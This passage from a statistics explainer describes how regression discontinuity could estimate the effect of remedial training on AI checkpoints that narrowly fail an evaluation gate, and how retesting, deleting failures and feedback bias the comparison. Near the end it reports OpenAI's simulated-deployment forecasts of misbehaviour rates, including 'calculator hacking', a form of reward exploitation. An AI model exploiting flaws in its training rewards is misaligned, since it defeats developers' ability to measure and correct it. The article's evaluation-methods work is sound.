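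The error is only 0.9 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On average, a model's retest score is only 69% as far from 70 as its gate score was, so the weakest models improve the most without any intervention.

| Gate score | Expected retest score without training | Expected retest score with training | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63.1 | 66.1 | 6.1 |
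| 65 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 4.5 |
| 70 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 |
| Just under 75 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

The training adds 3 points to every model, but a developer who trusted the last column would conclude that it works four times as well on very weak models as on near misses.

Using the models that passed as a comparison group makes the estimate of the training's effect worse. They average 76.4 on a fresh test and the retrained models average 70.9, so the training seems to lower scores by 5.5 points, but the two groups already differed in quality before the training started.

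Regression discontinuity avoids both errors by comparing models that score just above and just below the pass mark. A model that scores 74.9 gets the training and one that scores 75.1 doesn't, although the two are probably about equally good.

### From school awards to lung scans

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the design in 1960. They studied how public recognition affects talented school students. A test score determined which students received a certificate of merit, so students who narrowly won one made a good comparison group for students who narrowly missed out.

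*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2022) describes how researchers first overlooked the method, then came to regard it as one of the most credible alternatives to a randomised experiment. It suits any policy with a sharp numerical rule. In 1965, for example, the American government helped the country's 300 poorest counties, those with poverty rates of about 59.2% or more, apply for money from Head Start, a programme of social services. Decades later, Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller estimated the programme's effect on child mortality by comparing counties slightly above and below that rate.

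Doctors follow many rules of this kind. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains current practice with a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. Guidelines recommended a scan if the patient's blood level of a substance called D-dimer exceeded a cutoff, usually 500 nanograms per millilitre. The scan requires an injection of contrast dye, and Goulden and colleagues wanted to know whether the dye damages the kidneys.

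Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average, and those below it were about 50. Kidneys weaken with age, so comparing the two whole groups could have made the scan look harmful even if it wasn't. Near the cutoff, the age difference was much smaller, and the patients were also similar in other measured ways.

### The jump and the slope

The running variable is the score that determines which side of the threshold a unit falls on. Here it is the gate score, *S*. For each model, let *Y*(1) be the fresh score it would get with remedial training and *Y*(0) the fresh score it would get without it. We can observe only one of these scores for each model, because a model either had the training or didn't.

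The design assumes that the averages of *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) among models with a given gate score both change smoothly as that score passes *c*. This is the continuity assumption. There must also be some models close to *c* on each side. If both conditions hold, any sudden step in the observed average of *Y* at *c* must come from the training:

effect at *c* = E[*Y* | *S* just below *c*] − E[*Y* | *S* just above *c*]

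In the running example, the models just below 75 average 76.5 on the fresh test and those just above average 73.5. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a jump of 3 points, which is the true effect. Most textbooks subtract in the other order because their treatments go to units above the threshold.

Noise in the test makes the assumption easier to believe. Among models that scored 74.9 at the gate, true scores average 73.4, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Among models that scored 75.1, the spread is the same and the average is only 0.14 points higher. A difference of 0.2 points in gate score therefore barely changes the mix of models, and without the training it would barely change the average fresh score.

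Away from the pass mark, the average fresh score rises by 0.69 points for each extra point of gate score. This slope reflects selection, since models with higher gate scores tend to be better, and it would exist even if the developer had never retrained a model. The jump at the pass mark comes from what the developer did to the models that failed.

If the developer deletes failed models immediately, there are no fresh scores for models that first scored below 75, so there is no jump to measure. If the developer gives them a fresh test before deleting them, the line of fresh scores will pass through 73.5 at the pass mark without a jump, because nothing happened to the models on either side. Those scores would still help estimate the recipe's average, but the discontinuity design needs an action that might change the outcome.

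### Fitting a line on each side

The simplest estimate compares the average fresh scores of models slightly below and slightly above the mark. In the running example, a window of 2 points on each side gives about 1.6 instead of 3. A window of 5 points gives −0.3, so the training appears to do slight harm. Both estimates are too low because the models above the mark are better on average, and even a narrow window includes some of that difference.

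Researchers therefore usually fit a straight line on each side and extend both lines to the pass mark. This is called local linear regression. The researcher first chooses a bandwidth, *h*, and ignores models more than *h* points from *c*. Each remaining model often gets a weight that shrinks with distance:

weight = 1 − |*S* − *c*| ÷ *h*

On each side separately, a program then finds the numbers *a* and *b* that minimise the weighted sum of

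(*Y* − *a* − *b*(*S* − *c*))²

The slope *b* accounts for the effect of selection. The intercept *a* is the estimated average fresh score at the pass mark, and the difference between the two intercepts is the estimated effect.

A wide bandwidth includes more models and makes the estimate less noisy, but a straight line may fit badly over a long range. For example, fresh scores might level off near the top of the scale because the best models answer almost everything correctly. The running example has no such bend, so any bandwidth would give the right answer on average. With real data, software usually picks the bandwidth that minimises the estimated mean squared error, which combines the error from a badly fitting line with the error from having few observations.

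Choosing the bandwidth by a fixed rule also prevents researchers from trying several and publishing the most impressive result, which would be another form of selection. Fitting a curve with many bends to all the data on each side of the pass mark isn't a good alternative, because such curves tend to behave erratically at their ends, and both curves end at the pass mark.

Even the best bandwidth leaves some error from the poor fit, which ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. A rough calculation in Cattaneo and Titiunik's review suggests that an interval meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time might contain it only 80% of the time. The usual remedy is to estimate the error, subtract it, and widen the interval to allow for uncertainty about the correction.

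Another approach treats models in a small window around the pass mark as if they had been randomly assigned to pass or fail, and analyses them like a randomised experiment. This requires scores inside the window to be unrelated to the outcome. In the running example they are related, however narrow the window is. With a window of half a point on each side, the estimate would still be about 0.3 points too low, and only about four in 100 models would fall inside.

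Few developers have enough runs for a precise estimate by any of these methods. In the running example, about 42 of 100 runs would fall within 5 points of the mark. Lines fitted to those 42, with equal weights, would estimate the jump with a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is larger than the 3-point effect. The developer would need roughly 950 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Averaging many fresh tests of each model would cut this to about 400 by removing most of the noise in *Y*, and tests are much cheaper than training runs.

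No company will train a frontier model 400 times, but automated research on small models, like the experiments by Chen and colleagues, might include that many training runs.

### Waivers and partial compliance

When every model scoring below 75 gets the training and no model above it does, researchers call the design sharp. In practice, staff might waive the training for a model they need urgently, or order it for a model that passed but worried them. The design is then fuzzy, because crossing the mark changes a model's chance of getting the training but doesn't determine whether it gets it.

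Suppose that 80% of the models just below the mark get the training, and so do 10% of those just above. Crossing the mark changes the share of trained models by 70 percentage points. If training adds 3 points to every model, the average fresh score jumps by only 2.1. Dividing one jump by the other recovers the effect of the training:

2.1 ÷ 0.7 = 3

A direct comparison of trained and untrained models near the mark could be biased, because staff may have granted waivers to models that looked better than their scores. The untrained group would then have had an advantage from the start. The ratio avoids this problem because it groups models only by which side of the mark they fell on.

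If the effect varies between models, the ratio estimates the average effect for compliers, the models that get the training if they fall just below the mark and don't get it if they fall just above. This also assumes that no model would get the training only if it passed, and that failing affects the fresh score only through the training. The second assumption would be false if engineers also rewrote the instructions of every failed model.

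The lung scans were a fuzzy case because doctors didn't always follow the guideline. Crossing the D-dimer cutoff changed later kidney function by −0.1 units, on a scale where 90 or above is normal. For patients who had the scan because they were above the cutoff, the estimated effect was −0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 4.0. This interval is about four times as wide as the one for crossing the cutoff, which implies crossing it led to a scan in about a quarter of cases. The study found no evidence of harm, but even with 156,028 patients it couldn't rule out a moderate effect.

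OpenAI's safety reviews would be harder to study this way because they aren't decided by a single score with a published pass mark. A fuzzy regression discontinuity design might work if one score had a known threshold that strongly influenced the decision. If the reviewers form an overall judgement instead, there is no threshold around which to compare models.

### Why the jump doesn't measure progress

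Suppose next year's recipe is better and its runs average 72 instead of 70, while the remedial training stays the same. Models with a gate score of 75 now average 77.1 on a fresh test with the training and 74.1 without it, so the jump is still 3 points. If the developer instead keeps the old recipe and finds better remedial training, the jump grows.

Regression discontinuity therefore can't replace the missing scores of failed models in a chart of progress. But a developer who knows the true effect of the training can better decide whether to use computing power to retrain failures or start new runs.

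The estimate applies only to models near the pass mark. Training that adds 3 points to a model at 75 might add 10 to a model at 55, which has more room to improve, or nothing if that model has a deeper fault. In the running example the effect is the same at every score, but a real developer couldn't tell that from the jump at the pass mark alone.

### Using the noise in the test

Local linear regression doesn't require knowing how noisy the test is. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses this information directly. In the running example, a model with a true score of 73 passes 31% of the time, and one with a true score of 77 passes 69% of the time. Among models with the same true score, luck alone determines which fail and get the training, as in a randomised experiment.

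If the developer could see true scores, it could simply compare passing and failing models that had the same one. It can't, so the method assigns weights to the gate scores instead. Write *w*(*s*) for the weight given to a model that scored *s*. For a model with true score *t*, add up the weight it would receive at each failing score, multiplied by its chance of getting that score:

*h*_fail(*t*) = sum over *s* below *c* of *w*(*s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *T* = *t*)

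The function *h*_pass(*t*) is defined in the same way for scores at or above *c*. The noise distribution supplies the probabilities, so both functions can be calculated without knowing any model's true score. If the weights make the two functions equal at every *t*, the weighted groups of failures and passes contain the same mix of true scores, so the difference between their weighted average outcomes is the effect of the training.

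Balancing the groups perfectly usually isn't practical, because the weights required can make the estimate very noisy, so the method minimises a combination of the noise and the worst possible bias. When the effect is the same for all models, the bias is at most *M* times the largest gap between the two functions, where *M* is the most that any model's expected outcome without training can differ from a central value. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a model later caused an incident, *M* can't be more than 1. The confidence interval is wide enough to allow for the remaining bias.

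Eckles and colleagues tried this on records of 11,306 South African patients with HIV. Guidelines recommended immediate treatment for patients with fewer than 350 CD4 immune cells per microlitre, so, as in the remedial training example, the treatment went to those below the mark. Using local linear regression, they estimated that immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in contact with the medical system about a year later by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25.

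The researchers measured the noise using a separate dataset in which a laboratory had tested 553 people twice. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, so a patient with a true count of 350 could easily get a result of 290 or 420. Whether a patient near the cutoff received treatment was therefore close to random. The noise-based method gave an effect of 11 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 21. This is less precise than the first estimate, but it doesn't rely on a straight line fitting well near the cutoff.

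Noise in the running variable guarantees some smoothness, but not enough to justify the straight lines. When the researchers allowed for all the curvature that the noise model permitted, the interval from local linear regression ran from −21 to 19 points.

An AI developer can measure test noise in the same way as the laboratory, by testing each model twice and taking the difference between its two scores. These differences have twice the variance of the noise, so dividing their standard deviation by √2 gives the standard deviation of the noise. In the running example, the differences would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the noise would have a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

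The second test needs new questions to capture all the noise. Repeating the same questions, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, captures only part of it, but that may be enough. Eckles and colleagues show that the method remains valid when the researcher underestimates the noise, though it becomes less precise because fewer models seem to have passed or failed by chance. They don't guarantee that it remains valid when the researcher overestimates the noise, so a cautious developer should use a low estimate.

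The method also requires that, among models with the same true score, luck at the gate is unrelated to the later outcome. A later test that reused some of the gate's questions would violate this requirement, because a model that was lucky on them once would probably be lucky again. When a test counts correct answers, its noise is roughly binomial, and no choice of weights can then remove the bias completely, however many models the developer has.

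In return, researchers can use the method to estimate some effects that an ordinary discontinuity analysis can't. These include the effect of raising the pass mark to 77, which would send models scoring between 75 and 77 to remedial training, and the effect of switching to a less noisy test. Both estimates become less certain the further the change is from current practice, because chance rarely shifts a model's score that far.

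### Systems that defer to humans

Researchers have already used regression discontinuity to evaluate AI systems, but they compared individual decisions rather than models. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that classify easy cases themselves and pass difficult ones to a person. Such a system gives each case a reject score, which estimates whether the person is more likely than the model to be right. If the score reaches a threshold, the person decides.

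The running variable is the reject score, and the outcome is whether the final answer is correct. The jump at the threshold shows how much more accurate the human is than the model on borderline cases. This is useful when an outside auditor can see only the answers the system used, not the answers the model would have given on cases passed to the human.

The researchers tested seven systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones, which covered everyday images, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays. They set the threshold so that the model kept between 10% and 90% of cases, and used local linear regression to estimate the jump each time.

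The results were clearest on the artificial data, which was designed so that the model was better at some cases and the human at others. When the model kept only 20% of cases, the human was 36 percentage points less accurate than the model at the threshold, so the system was handing too many cases to the human. When the model kept 60%, the human was 49 points more accurate, so the system was handing over too few. When the model kept between 40% and 50%, the difference wasn't significant, and the whole system was most accurate.

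A developer could similarly use the jump at a gate to decide which models get remedial training. If the training still adds 3 points at the pass mark, models slightly above the mark would probably benefit too, and the developer should consider raising the score below which models are retrained if it has enough compute for the extra runs.

On the real datasets, many of the jumps weren't statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest two reasons: the test sets were small, and the human and the model may have been about equally good near the threshold. They also set a strict standard, a p-value below 0.000075, because they were testing 665 hypotheses at once. A few results met it. The model beat the human at some thresholds on the galaxy images. On hate speech, when one system's model kept 90% of cases, the human was 35 points more accurate than the model at the threshold.

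When the researchers could see the model's answers for every case, they compared the model's answer directly with the human's in each case that went to a human, so they didn't need the discontinuity. AI developers can often make a similar direct comparison because a model, unlike a patient, can be copied. A developer who saved the failed checkpoints can give the originals and the retrained versions the same fresh test. In the running example, the originals would average 67.9 and the retrained versions 70.9. The discontinuity design is most useful when the originals no longer exist or when the outcome occurs only in real use.

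### Gates for AI checkpoints

There appears to be no published study that applies regression discontinuity to AI checkpoints that failed a gate. The closest work comes from medicine, where AI models already produce many of the scores that trigger treatment. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) deals with hospital alerts based on scores that change throughout a patient's stay. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) addresses a problem that AI developers would share. Standard versions of regression discontinuity assume that the risk model and the threshold stay fixed, but hospitals keep updating both. The paper works out the scores that patients would have received if they had arrived in a different order, and uses them to find comparable patients.

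Some AI researchers publish exact rules for accepting checkpoints. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) is about world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Its most common rule accepts a checkpoint only if one measure of the model's internal consistency is at most 0.3 and another is at least 0.95. The researchers chose these thresholds to identify checkpoints that can plan successfully, and they arrived at the same pair with 13 of the 14 combinations of tasks they used to choose them.

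The comparison needs to be modified when an evaluation has two pass marks, because a model can narrowly fail in many ways. It might just miss the first mark and easily clear the second, or the reverse. Remedial training might help one kind of near miss and not the other, so its effect can differ along the boundary between passing and failing. Researchers who study schools with separate language and mathematics exams estimate the effect at several points on that boundary, or estimate an average across all the near misses. An AI developer with separate marks for capability and safety could do the same, but it would have to split an already small number of models among several comparisons.

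## When the comparison at the pass mark fails

Comparing near misses with narrow passes works when models land on one side of the mark or the other by luck. Developers can undermine the comparison without meaning to, because they want their models to pass and they control the test. They can also delete models or scores that the comparison needs. Even if they do neither, they may have too few models to compare.

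### Retesting until a model passes

Suppose the developer in the running example retests every failing model once, on new questions. Models that pass the retest skip the remedial training, and the developer keeps only each model's latest score. Of the models that first scored just under 75, 38% pass the retest.

A model can now get a recorded score just above the pass mark of 75 on its first attempt, or on its second after failing the first, but it can get one just below 75 only by failing twice. Models just above the mark therefore outnumber those just below by 2.6 to 1. They are also better on average, because models that passed on their first attempt tend to be better than those that failed it. Comparing the two groups gives a training effect of 2.2 points instead of 3.

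This problem wouldn't arise if every model took the same number of tests. If each model took two tests and needed 75 on the better one, the gate would be more lenient, but the better score would still be a valid running variable.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed the standard check for this kind of pile-up, known as the density test. It counts the units in many narrow bands of the score, fits a line to the counts on each side of the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two lines where they meet it. Write *f*₊ and *f*₋ for the estimated densities just above and just below the cutoff, *n* for the number of units and *h* for the bandwidth. The test divides ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋ by its approximate standard error:

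√[(4.8 ÷ *nh*) × (1 ÷ *f*₊ + 1 ÷ *f*₋)]

McCrary tried this on elections to the US House of Representatives and on House votes on bills. The density of vote shares was smooth around 50% in the elections, where candidates can't control their share exactly. In the votes on bills, where members can make deals and count votes beforehand, the density jumped at the point where a bill passes.

In the retesting example, with a bandwidth of 5 points, the formula implies that the density test would detect the pile-up 99% of the time with 950 runs but only 28% of the time with 100. If staff reran the evaluation for only a few favoured models, so that the density above the pass mark was 1.25 times the density below it, the density test would miss the smaller pile-up about 80% of the time, even with 950 runs.

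The test can also miss bias or signal it where there is none. McCrary imagines teachers who decide which students go to summer school by adjusting exam scores near the pass mark. If they move equal numbers of students up and down according to who would benefit, the comparison is biased even though the density stays smooth. Giving bonus points to randomly chosen students who narrowly failed makes the density jump without causing bias. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) sets out the extra assumption about manipulation that the test needs to detect the kind that biases the comparison.

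Training a model to do well on a test usually doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the developer still can't choose whether the model scores 74.9 or 75.1. This is what McCrary calls partial manipulation, where people influence their score but chance still affects it, as opposed to complete manipulation, where they control it. The comparison fails when the developer tunes and retests a model until it passes, then treats the final score as if it were the only one.

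### Going back to the first score

The simplest remedy is to use each model's first gate score as the running variable. Nobody has reacted to that score yet, so the difference between a 74.9 and a 75.1 is still due to luck.

The design then becomes fuzzy, because some models that fail at first pass the retest and skip the training. Crossing the mark on the first test changes the share of trained models by 62 percentage points, and the average fresh score jumps by 1.85. Dividing 1.85 by 0.62 gives about 3, the correct effect, assuming that taking a second test doesn't itself change the model. The estimate is also less precise, so the developer would need about 2.6 times as many runs to get the same precision as before.

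If the first scores no longer exist, researchers can calculate a range for the effect. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, divide the units near the cutoff into two types. For "potentially-assigned" units, the usual assumptions hold. "Always-assigned" units end up on the favoured side whatever happens, though nobody need have cheated. The jump in the density gives the always-assigned share of the units just above the cutoff:

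τ = 1 − *f*₋ ÷ *f*₊

Nobody knows which units these are, so the method covers the two extreme cases. In the example with a few favoured models, τ is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. The researcher removes the fifth of narrow passes with the lowest fresh scores and calculates the effect from the rest, then repeats the calculation, removing the highest fifth instead. Each removal moves the average by about 1.8 points, so an observed jump of 3 points gives a range from 1.2 to 4.8. Averaging several fresh tests per model would narrow the range, because the highest and lowest scores would be closer to the average.

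In the original retesting example, τ is 62% and the range is about −3 to 7. That range is nearly useless, and saving one extra number per model would have avoided the problem.

Gerard and colleagues recommend calculating the bounds even when the density test detects no jump, since the test can miss one in a small sample. They applied their method to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where they found clear signs of manipulation around an eligibility cutoff. They could still conclude that taking up the insurance increased its covered duration by at least 35.4 days.

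They also criticise a popular shortcut called the doughnut hole, in which researchers drop the observations closest to the cutoff and extend the lines across the gap. This relies on strong assumptions about how the manipulation happened. It would work especially poorly for retesting, because a lucky second score can be well above the pass mark, outside any small hole.

### Scores that respond to earlier decisions

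A related problem arises when an earlier decision changes the score. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* studies hospitals that calculate a patient's risk many times and alert staff whenever it reaches a threshold. To evaluate the alerts, some researchers use each patient's highest score as the running variable. This correctly identifies who triggered an alert, but the highest score may have been recorded after an earlier alert changed the patient's care.

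In the paper's model, each patient has two scores, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert. Suppose a patient's first score is just above the threshold, and the resulting care lowers the second score. The first score is then the patient's maximum, so the patient counts as a borderline case, even though the second score might have been very high without the alert. Patients whose maximum is just below the threshold never triggered an alert, so both of their scores were low without the extra care. The group just above the threshold therefore includes some sicker people, which makes the alerts look less helpful than they are.

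In one example, the alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, but the analysis estimates an increase of 1 point. With more data, the usual 95% intervals narrow around the wrong value, so they contain the true effect less often. In simulations of this example, they contained the true effect 81.5% of the time with 20,000 patients and 32.5% with 200,000. Narrower bandwidths and machine-learning adjustments didn't remove the bias.

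The usefulness of the density test depends on how alerts affect later scores. If alerts only lower them, the bias equals the relative jump in the density multiplied by the difference in prognosis between the patients the feedback adds above the threshold and those just below it. In a milder version of the example, the relative jump is 0.2 and the difference is 10 percentage points, so the bias is 2 points and the estimated benefit is half the true one. If alerts lower some scores and raise others, the density can be smooth even when the estimate is badly wrong.

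The paper doesn't discuss AI training, but developers could plausibly run into the same problem. A developer might audit each run every week and add safety training whenever the rate of bad behaviour reaches a threshold, and an analyst might later summarise each run by its worst audit. The extra training should lower later rates, but reaching the threshold might also lead staff to look harder and find more bad behaviour. Because these responses could push the measured rates in opposite directions, a smooth density of worst-audit rates around the threshold wouldn't show that the comparison is sound.

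Here too, the analyst can use the first audit as the running variable and treat the design as fuzzy. In the hospital simulations, this gave an average effect of −3.9 points, close to the true −4. The method works only if early and late interventions are equally effective, which is questionable for AI because correcting a model early in training may be easier or harder than correcting it at the end.

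### Failed models without a fresh score

Deleting only some of the failed models before a fresh test is more dangerous than deleting them all, because the analysis will still produce an estimate, which may be biased.

Suppose the developer retrains every model that fails, then deletes the weakest fifth of them before the rest take a fresh test. The remaining models that originally scored just under 75 now average 77.6, while the models that narrowly passed average 73.5. The retraining appears to add 4.2 points when it actually adds 3. If it had done nothing, it would still appear to add 1.2.

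Schools and hospitals have the same problem. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) gives the examples of final test scores, which exist only for students who don't drop out, and quality of life after a new drug, which can be measured only in patients who survive. In *Ability, Gender, and Performance Standards*, Lindo, Sanders and Oreopoulos (2008) compared university students whose grades fell just below or just above the standard for academic probation. Students on probation were more likely to leave, but the grades of those who stayed improved. The researchers therefore had to check whether the departures alone could explain the improvement, and concluded that they couldn't.

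Dong (2019) extended regression discontinuity to cases like these. Her method separates the effect of crossing the threshold on whether an outcome exists from its effect on the outcome itself. The first effect is simple to check by comparing the share of models with a fresh score on each side of the mark. In the AI example, all the models just above the mark have one, but only 80% of those just below do, which is a sign that comparing their scores may be misleading.

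The second part requires bounds, which work much like those for manipulation. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests (2023)* explains the logic for experiments. If failing never causes a developer to keep a model it would otherwise have deleted, 80% of the models near the mark would stay in the record whether they passed or failed. The narrow passes include these models and the 20% that would have disappeared had they failed. Removing the lowest fifth of the narrow passes' fresh scores gives an average of 75.3, and removing the highest fifth gives 71.6. Subtracting these averages from 77.6 puts the effect between 2.3 and 6.0 points, a range that includes the true 3. The bounds apply only to models that would have survived either way.

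The bounds widen as the developer deletes more models, and disappear if it deletes all of them. It's much easier to run the fresh test before deleting any models.

### Coarse scores and flexible rules

Fitting a line to each side of the pass mark requires a range of scores close to it. A test with noise of 4 points has about 130 questions, so its scores move in steps of about 0.8 points, and only about 13 different scores lie within 5 points of the mark. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that when scores move in steps, the effective number of observations for fitting lines is the number of distinct scores, however many models share each one. The steps on this test are probably small enough. But if a judge rates models from 1 to 5 and a 4 passes, the highest failing score is 3, which is too far below the mark to count as a near miss.

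If each model's score is a rounded average of many ratings, researchers can use the unrounded average as the running variable, with a cutoff at 3.5. Otherwise, they can compare the models rated 3 with those rated 4, but they have to assume that the two groups would have done equally well without the training, which is rarely believable.

When a model must clear several marks, the analyst can also construct a single running variable by calculating how far the model is above or below each mark and keeping the lowest margin. If that margin is negative, the model missed at least one mark. The margins need a common scale, such as standard deviations, and must all come from scores recorded before any retraining, or the feedback problem returns.

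Human judgement does the most damage when it affects the scores. Staff might look for broken questions only when a promising model narrowly fails, then remove enough of them for it to pass. They might also set the pass mark after seeing the results, just below a model they want to keep. Recording the pass mark and the rules for invalid questions before the test would prevent both. If reviewers leave the scores alone but often overrule them, the fuzzy design still works in principle, but it needs more data. If crossing the mark changes the share of models that get trained by only 20 percentage points, the developer needs 25 times as many runs as it would if reviewers always followed the rule.

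Failing an evaluation can also trigger several changes at once, such as remedial training, closer monitoring and a new team of engineers. The jump in outcomes at the pass mark then measures the combined effect of these changes.

Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking that characteristics fixed before the test, such as a model's size or its score at an earlier checkpoint, don't jump at the mark. They also recommend checking that fresh scores don't jump where nothing changes, such as at 70 or 80 in the running example. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the comparison is valid, and small samples make them easy to pass. In the retesting example, average scores on an earlier test would differ by only 0.8 points across the mark, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 13,000 runs.

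### Checkpoints from the same run

A developer with too few models can't make up the shortfall by counting every checkpoint separately, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and all the checkpoints from one run share its seed. For example, the ten runs that van der Wal and colleagues trained at each model size produced 1,540 checkpoints per size, 154 from each run.

If each run contributes *m* checkpoints whose outcomes have a correlation of *r*, an average over all of them is about as precise as an average over this many independent models:

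total checkpoints ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With 20 checkpoints from each of 50 runs and a correlation of 0.7 between checkpoints from the same run, the 1,000 checkpoints provide about as much information as 70 independent models. This figure applies when all of a run's checkpoints fall on the same side of the pass mark. If they fall on both sides, whatever they share partly cancels out in the comparison, so less information is lost.

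However, checkpoints on both sides of the pass mark may not be independent. If the developer changes the training after a checkpoint fails, every later checkpoint in that run inherits the change, including those that pass. The safest choice is to use only the first checkpoint in each run to reach the gate. An analyst who uses more should calculate the uncertainty with the run, rather than the checkpoint, as the unit.

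### How many models the comparison needs

Among models with the same gate score, fresh scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two group averages at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5.2² ÷ 3² ≈ 47 models

This is too optimistic for regression discontinuity, which fits lines to remove the bias in simple averages and is less precise as a result. The estimate uses the end of each line, where the line is least certain. For evenly spread scores, the variance there is four times that of an average, so each side needs about 190 models.

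Most runs also score too far from the mark to help. The table shows how many the developer would have to train in total.

| Comparison | Models used | Runs trained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averages, within half a point of the mark | 94 | 2,200 |
| Fitted lines, within 5 points | 400 | 950 |
| Random assignment to training, within 5 points | 94 | 225 |

The last row is a variation that Cattaneo and Titiunik call a "tie-breaker" design. Models far below the mark always get the training, models far above it never do, and those in between are assigned at random. A developer that controls its own gate could adopt this rule and would need less than a quarter as many runs.

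Frontier releases are far too few, since a company that finished one flagship a month would need 79 years to reach 950.

Experiments on small models are more promising. The automated researchers studied by Chen and colleagues tried 1,601 training methods, but across ten problems, and the agents presumably copied each other's successes, so the results weren't independent. A developer could instead run one recipe with many seeds. With the more typical standard deviations of 2 for true scores and 1.5 for noise, and a pass mark equally far above average, detecting a 3-point effect would take about 130 runs, and detecting a 1-point effect about 1,200.

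Staff can check a model's behaviour many times during a reinforcement learning run and decide each time whether to intervene. But decisions within the same run influence each other, so a hundred checks on one run provide less evidence than a hundred runs.

Testing each model for many behaviours, each with its own pass mark and remedial training, also provides more data. Ten models tested for 100 behaviours give 1,000 results. This works best if training against one fault doesn't affect the other behaviours. If the training adds 3 points to the behaviour that failed and 1 point to those that passed, the jump at the pass mark will be only 2 points.

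### Combining gates and looking beyond the mark

To combine results from several gates, researchers usually measure each score as a distance from its gate's pass mark and fit one pair of lines to all the data. The pooled jump is an average that gives more weight to gates with more models near their marks. Suppose training adds 1 point at a gate with 300 models near the mark and 9 points at a gate with 100. The pooled effect is 3 points, which is wrong for both gates. If both gates have the same number of models near their marks next year, the pooled effect rises to 5 points without any change in the training.

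Pooling therefore makes most sense when the gates use similar tests and remedies. The analyst also has to assume that a point means the same thing on every scale, and to account for models that appear at several gates.

Another weakness of the design is that its result applies only near the mark, but gates with different marks can help. For example, one team might retrain models that score below 70, and another those that score below 80. At a gate score of 65, both teams retrain their models, and the second team's do 2 points better on a fresh test. At 75, only the second team retrains, and its models do 5 points better. If the gap between the teams is still 2 points at 75, retraining adds 3 points there, well away from either mark.

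This relies on what economists call the constant bias assumption, that the gap between the groups stays the same as the score changes. In an empirical example, Okamoto and Ozaki (2024) found that the assumption worked reasonably well when people couldn't change their score through effort and the groups were expected to be similar. AI teams that tune their models to clear their own pass marks don't meet the first condition. With a single gate, there is no second team to compare with, so a developer who wants to know how the training affects a model that scores 55 has to retrain some models with that score and leave others alone.

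## Other ways to correct for missing models

Most readers of a progress chart want to know a recipe's average quality, which a comparison at the pass mark can't recover. A developer that kept the first gate score of every run can simply average those scores. The result, 70 in the running example, is right apart from chance, because the noise tends to cancel out when the unlucky models are included.

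Corrections are needed when the failures' scores are lost, when the test has changed from one year to the next, or when the question is about something the gate doesn't measure, such as behaviour in real use. Several methods can help, but each requires more assumptions when the developer has kept less.

### Splitting the test

The easiest correction is to score the surviving models on questions that weren't used to select them. A developer can split its test at random, use one half to decide which models to keep, and report only the scores on the other half. Questions that share a text or template belong in the same half, because a model that gets lucky on one will probably get lucky on the others.

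In the running example, halving the number of questions raises the noise from 4 points to 5.7. With a pass mark of 75, 27% of runs now pass. They average 80.1 on the half used to select them and 75.3 on the other half, so reporting the score from the other half removes almost 5 points of luck. That score is still 5.3 points above the recipe's average of 70 because weaker runs were dropped.

The shorter gate also selects slightly weaker runs. If the developer adjusts the pass mark so that 24.4% of runs still pass, the survivors' true scores average 75.6 instead of 76.4. A developer that can get more questions should therefore use the whole test for the gate and give the survivors a new test, which only about a quarter of the runs will need.

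The method fails if staff use the second half to choose between models. It also can't detect training on data that resembles the test, because such training raises the scores on both halves.

OpenAI can get fresh scores from a test that is closer to real use than a set of exam questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

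Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any sensible forecast would get this right. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

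A simulated deployment needs no users, so a developer could run it on failed models too. But rates after release exist only for released models, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. If the forecasts inform the decision to release, they become gate scores, and those for released models will tend to be too low. OpenAI could avoid this by using one random half of the conversations for the decision and the other half for the forecast.

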